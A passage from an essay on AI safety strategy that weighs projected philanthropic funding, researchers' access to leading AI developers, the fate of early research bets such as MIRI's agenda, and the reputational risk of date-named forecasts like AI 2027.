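Forecasts of future funding are much higher. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, an online model of how much of this wealth might reach the field, gives $6.84 billion a year for AI safety in a strict sense. In the model, both funding sources become available in 2028, which would be too late for a scenario that ends in 2027.

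Both sources depend on the value of AI companies, so they would probably shrink together. A crash in AI shares would also make it harder to pay for the computing power behind new models. The expected money is therefore less likely to come in worlds where AI arrives late. A planner estimating how much work a 2045 scenario will receive should not simply extend today's funding forecasts, since most of them assume that the boom continues.

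### Access to the people who build AI

Kokotajlo gave a different reason to expect more influence over early AI when he put his question to LessWrong in 2020. He thought people worried about safety had unusually good access to the companies most likely to build advanced AI soon. He guessed that if it arrived within seven years, there was a 40% chance OpenAI would build it, a 20% chance DeepMind would, and a 40% chance someone else would. Some of his colleagues already worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and both companies seemed at least somewhat concerned about safety.

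He expected this advantage to fade. Leadership might pass to large technology companies and to government projects with prestigious academic advisers, and might also move from the United States to Asia, where he had fewer contacts. He also thought a later transition would probably be faster, because more computing power would be available for whatever new idea made advanced AI possible. People would then get fewer "warning shots", smaller accidents that might persuade them to act in time.

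One reader doubted that anyone could identify the leaders, because a social media company or a trading firm might have a more capable system and keep quiet about it. Kokotajlo thought Facebook could not afford to run a model as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 every time it chose a post for someone's feed. But he roughly calculated that this would have cost about $60 million a day, and Facebook was earning $191 million a day from advertising in 2019. Facebook could therefore have afforded it, and outsiders had no way to rule out the reader's suggestion.

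Another reader accepted that influence might move to Asia but denied that this was strong evidence about Kokotajlo's own influence. The reader compared the inference to predicting one person's income from a country's GDP, which can fall while that person's income rises. Kokotajlo answered that his ideas reached important people through a chain of acquaintances, which was much shorter in the United States. For example, his former boss shared a house with a top researcher at OpenAI.

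Kokotajlo's guess about the companies has held up well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two of the three leading developers in 2026, and the third, Anthropic, did not exist until 2021. None of the leading systems came from a trading firm or a social media feed.

It is harder to tell whether access brought influence. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, cost about $32 million a year in total (range $19 million to $54 million). Anthropic alone had raised more than $7 billion by then. Olson (2026) reckons in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might still fit on a single transatlantic flight. These figures do not measure influence directly, since a small team can matter a great deal if managers listen to it, but they make it hard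 to argue that safety researchers control what the companies do.

Outsiders have some access too. METR's researchers spent three months inside Anthropic before publishing their estimate of its progress. Such arrangements are still far from routine. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for much independent AI safety work, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, which would be unnecessary if the companies already inspected each other.

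Governments have more say over AI than in 2020, when hardly any had AI safety staff. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in 2023. By 2025, rough counts gave its AI Security Institute about 75 safety staff, the European AI Office about 50 and the equivalent American centre about 10. The public has shown less interest. In a Yale youth poll in spring 2026, voters ranked AI near the bottom of thirty issues. This partly fits Kokotajlo's expectation that power would move away from a few companies, but the shift has been small.

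The share of people in AI who work on safety is probably falling even as their number rises. AI capabilities research seems to have grown by something like 30–40% a year. If it continues at 35% while technical safety research grows at 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities research will fall to about two fifths of its current level in eight years. That supports Kokotajlo's view that a given safety researcher would find it harder to be heard later. It also means that the total amount of safety work could grow while safety researchers' influence declines.

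Closer ties to AI companies may also make people less willing to oppose them. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, has put one of OpenAI's founders in charge of this work. Some funders try to limit these ties. Coefficient Giving and its main donors now give their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, and the Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

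The argument that near-term scenarios offer better access is strong for some people and weak for others. A researcher at Anthropic would probably have much more influence over AI built in 2027 than over AI built by an unknown organisation in 2045. A student with no contacts in the industry has little influence to lose by waiting. One person who answered Kokotajlo in 2020 expected to have hardly any influence over the next four years, so they planned mainly for AI arriving four to twenty-five years away.

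### What the early bets led to

In 2014, MIRI followed a technical research programme that put little emphasis on deep learning. In 2016 it was still the field's largest research project, and MIRI's $1.75 million budget was more than a quarter of the field's spending. Deep learning went on to produce nearly all the important advances in AI. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) traces research directions through the events that marked them. It finds that agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoning agents that MIRI championed, had dwindled to a single event by 2024, the year MIRI turned from technical research to advocacy. Ord's argument about nearsightedness would predict this kind of loss.

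Other early research turned out to be closer to what people needed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper, dealt with practical difficulties in machine learning, and MacAskill cites it as an example of what deep learning's success had taught researchers about safety. The following year, AI Impacts wanted more research leaders to take up the paper's agenda. This agenda differed from MIRI's partly because deep learning had achieved more by 2016 than it had when MIRI chose its programme.

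According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, research directions seldom end outright; more often, other directions absorb them. Value learning, the study of how AI could learn what people want, had few notable events after 2021, but researchers still publish on it. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and has spread throughout the industry. This safety research had an enormous effect, but whether the effect was good is disputed. A commenter on the same overview argues that research on steering AI also makes it more useful, and so may bring dangerous systems closer. The amount of early research that survived is therefore not a measure of how much good it did.

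Early work on building the field has more visible results. Grants from the Future of Life Institute funded many small technical projects in 2016, and AI Impacts expected the people trained on them to move to larger centres as the grants ran out. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened the same year and was still active in 2025. A small group at Yale, mostly working for little or no pay, was beginning to study the global politics of AI when hardly anyone else did. *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. No other funder has since given nearly as much to the field.

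Ord suggested in 2014 that growth was the better investment, but the field's growth since then does not confirm this. An extra 1% of the field's funding in 2014 cost $17,500. Under the growth model from 2015, that money would have kept the whole field 1% larger ever since, and the extra 1% in 2026 would be worth about $18.5 million. But most of the growth probably had causes that an extra $17,500 would not have affected, such as the success of AI itself and the decisions of a few very rich donors. The model assumes that existing work causes later growth, so applying it to past growth cannot test that assumption.

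Research and growth also overlap. The field began to grow quickly after *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute. The book was research, but AI Impacts suggests counting it as outreach. If it helped convince Open Philanthropy, some of the best movement building of the decade was research. Ord had allowed for this when he said early research could make the subject credible and attract academics.

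In 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum again promoted Ord's essay, cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project, and added a poll on whether the community should have put more into growth during the previous ten years, even if that had meant doing less research. Only a few people explained their votes. One agreed slightly, because the community still lacked the talent and power that large problems demand, and because people had several times moved energy and money out of successful recruitment efforts, but hesitated to criticise a decade that had gone so well. Another pointed to the School for Moral Ambition, which persuaded Harvard students to consider careers that do good over highly paid ones. A third voted mainly because they believed that people worried about early AI had too much influence on the discussion.

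These comments are too few to show what the community thinks. The shortage of experienced people in 2026 is better evidence. Grantmakers, senior researchers and managers take years to train, and some of the people AI safety organisations now struggle to find could have started in 2016. This suggests that more recruitment then would have helped, at least if the recruits had stayed. It does not show that the money should have come from research. The whole field spent $6.6 million in 2016, so a single large donor could have doubled the spending on recruitment without taking anything from research.

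### When the date passes

Cotton-Barratt pointed out in 2015 that work on scenarios where AI arrives early would usually look foolish afterwards. If someone reasonably gives early arrival a 1% chance, then in most of the other 99% of cases, people will look back with better information and think the chance was always close to zero. It is hard to ask a researcher to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time. Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of looking foolish put more people off this work than the appeal of close and concrete problems attracted, and took that as a reason to encourage the work.

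Near-term work could also harm the rest of the field. If it grew so large that people saw it as a sign of confidence in an early date, and that date then passed, the public might stop listening to later warnings about AI. Cotton-Barratt thought people could guard against this but did not say how.

When *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. A reader discussing Ord's essay on broad timelines in 2026 thought it slightly disingenuous to name a scenario after a year that its authors did not expect to be decisive. The reader warned that if 2027 passed quietly, many people would dismiss the authors as technologists who are always wrong, and would miss the point. A later year would have kept the scenario relevant for longer.

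A co-author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing the date in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The others thought 2027 plausible enough. Another participant defended the choice by arguing that a step-by-step account of a project naturally leaves out unexpected delays, so the project finishes earlier in the account than in the author's best overall estimate. There is also a case for warning people about something that may well happen sooner than they think, even if it probably won't.

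The authors had published their full distributions, but much of the press reported the title as a prediction. Ord expects some people to treat the view as discredited when the year in the title ends, and the wider community may suffer as well. He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That message is less memorable than a single year, but harder to refute when any one year ends.

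Predicting early dates does not seem to have harmed the field much so far. Its funding has grown enormously while many of its best-known members were warning that AI might come soon. But this period has not been a good test of Cotton-Barratt's worry, because AI advanced quickly throughout and many sceptics moved their own dates closer. A proper test would be a widely publicised date that passed during a slump. By November 2026, Kokotajlo's group thought that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, so the title may turn out to be about right. That would make the authors look more prescient than their 2025 forecasts justified, while an uneventful 2027 would make them look more mistaken.

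The early bets are hard to judge by their results. Insuring a house for ten years isn't a mistake just because there was no fire. Research in 2014 that would have helped only if advanced AI had arrived by 2020 produced no visible benefit, but that was the likely result even if the research was well worth doing. Some of the bets are still open, because "soon" in 2015 meant by 2035, and people who prepared for advanced AI by then may still be right about the date.

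Looking at the projects that survived does not solve the problem either. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is easy to find, but there is no record of a project that was never started because its would-be founder chose research instead. Even for the successes, nobody knows how much would have happened anyway. Without the earlier work, Open Philanthropy might still have taken up AI safety in 2018, or it might have chosen another cause. A year of research or recruitment in 2014 would have mattered much more in the second case, and the growth figures are consistent with both.
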